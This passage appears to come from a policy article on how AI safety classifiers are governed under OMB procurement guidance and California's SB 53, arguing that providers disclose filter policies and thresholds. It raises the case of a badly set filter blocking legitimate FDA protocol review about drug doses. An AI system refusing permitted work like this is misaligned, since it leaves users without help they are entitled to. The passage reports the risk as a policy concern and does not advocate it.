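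The omission could affect an agency's work. Lawfare notes that the Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses a language model to help review clinical protocols, which discuss drugs and doses. A badly set filter could block some of that material even if the underlying model scored very well on benchmarks. Agencies must let users report outputs that violate the two principles, but wrongly blocking a question about doses might not violate either.

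OMB's guidance, which expires on 11 December 2027, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory rules for applying the guidance across the department, covering documentation and contract terms. The documents go to the agencies that buy the models, so the public may never see them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires some public disclosure from developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They must also publish a summary of their assessment of these risks when they release a new model.

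Under SB 53, a company that relies on a classifier to block help with biological weapons might have to describe it as a mitigation in its framework. The law doesn't expressly require the company to disclose the text of the classifier's policy, its threshold or its rate of wrongful blocks. Filters for ordinary drug questions fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 offers a possible model for handling secrets. A developer may remove information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for classifier policies would let a provider hide a list of suspicious phrases, but users would still know that the list existed.
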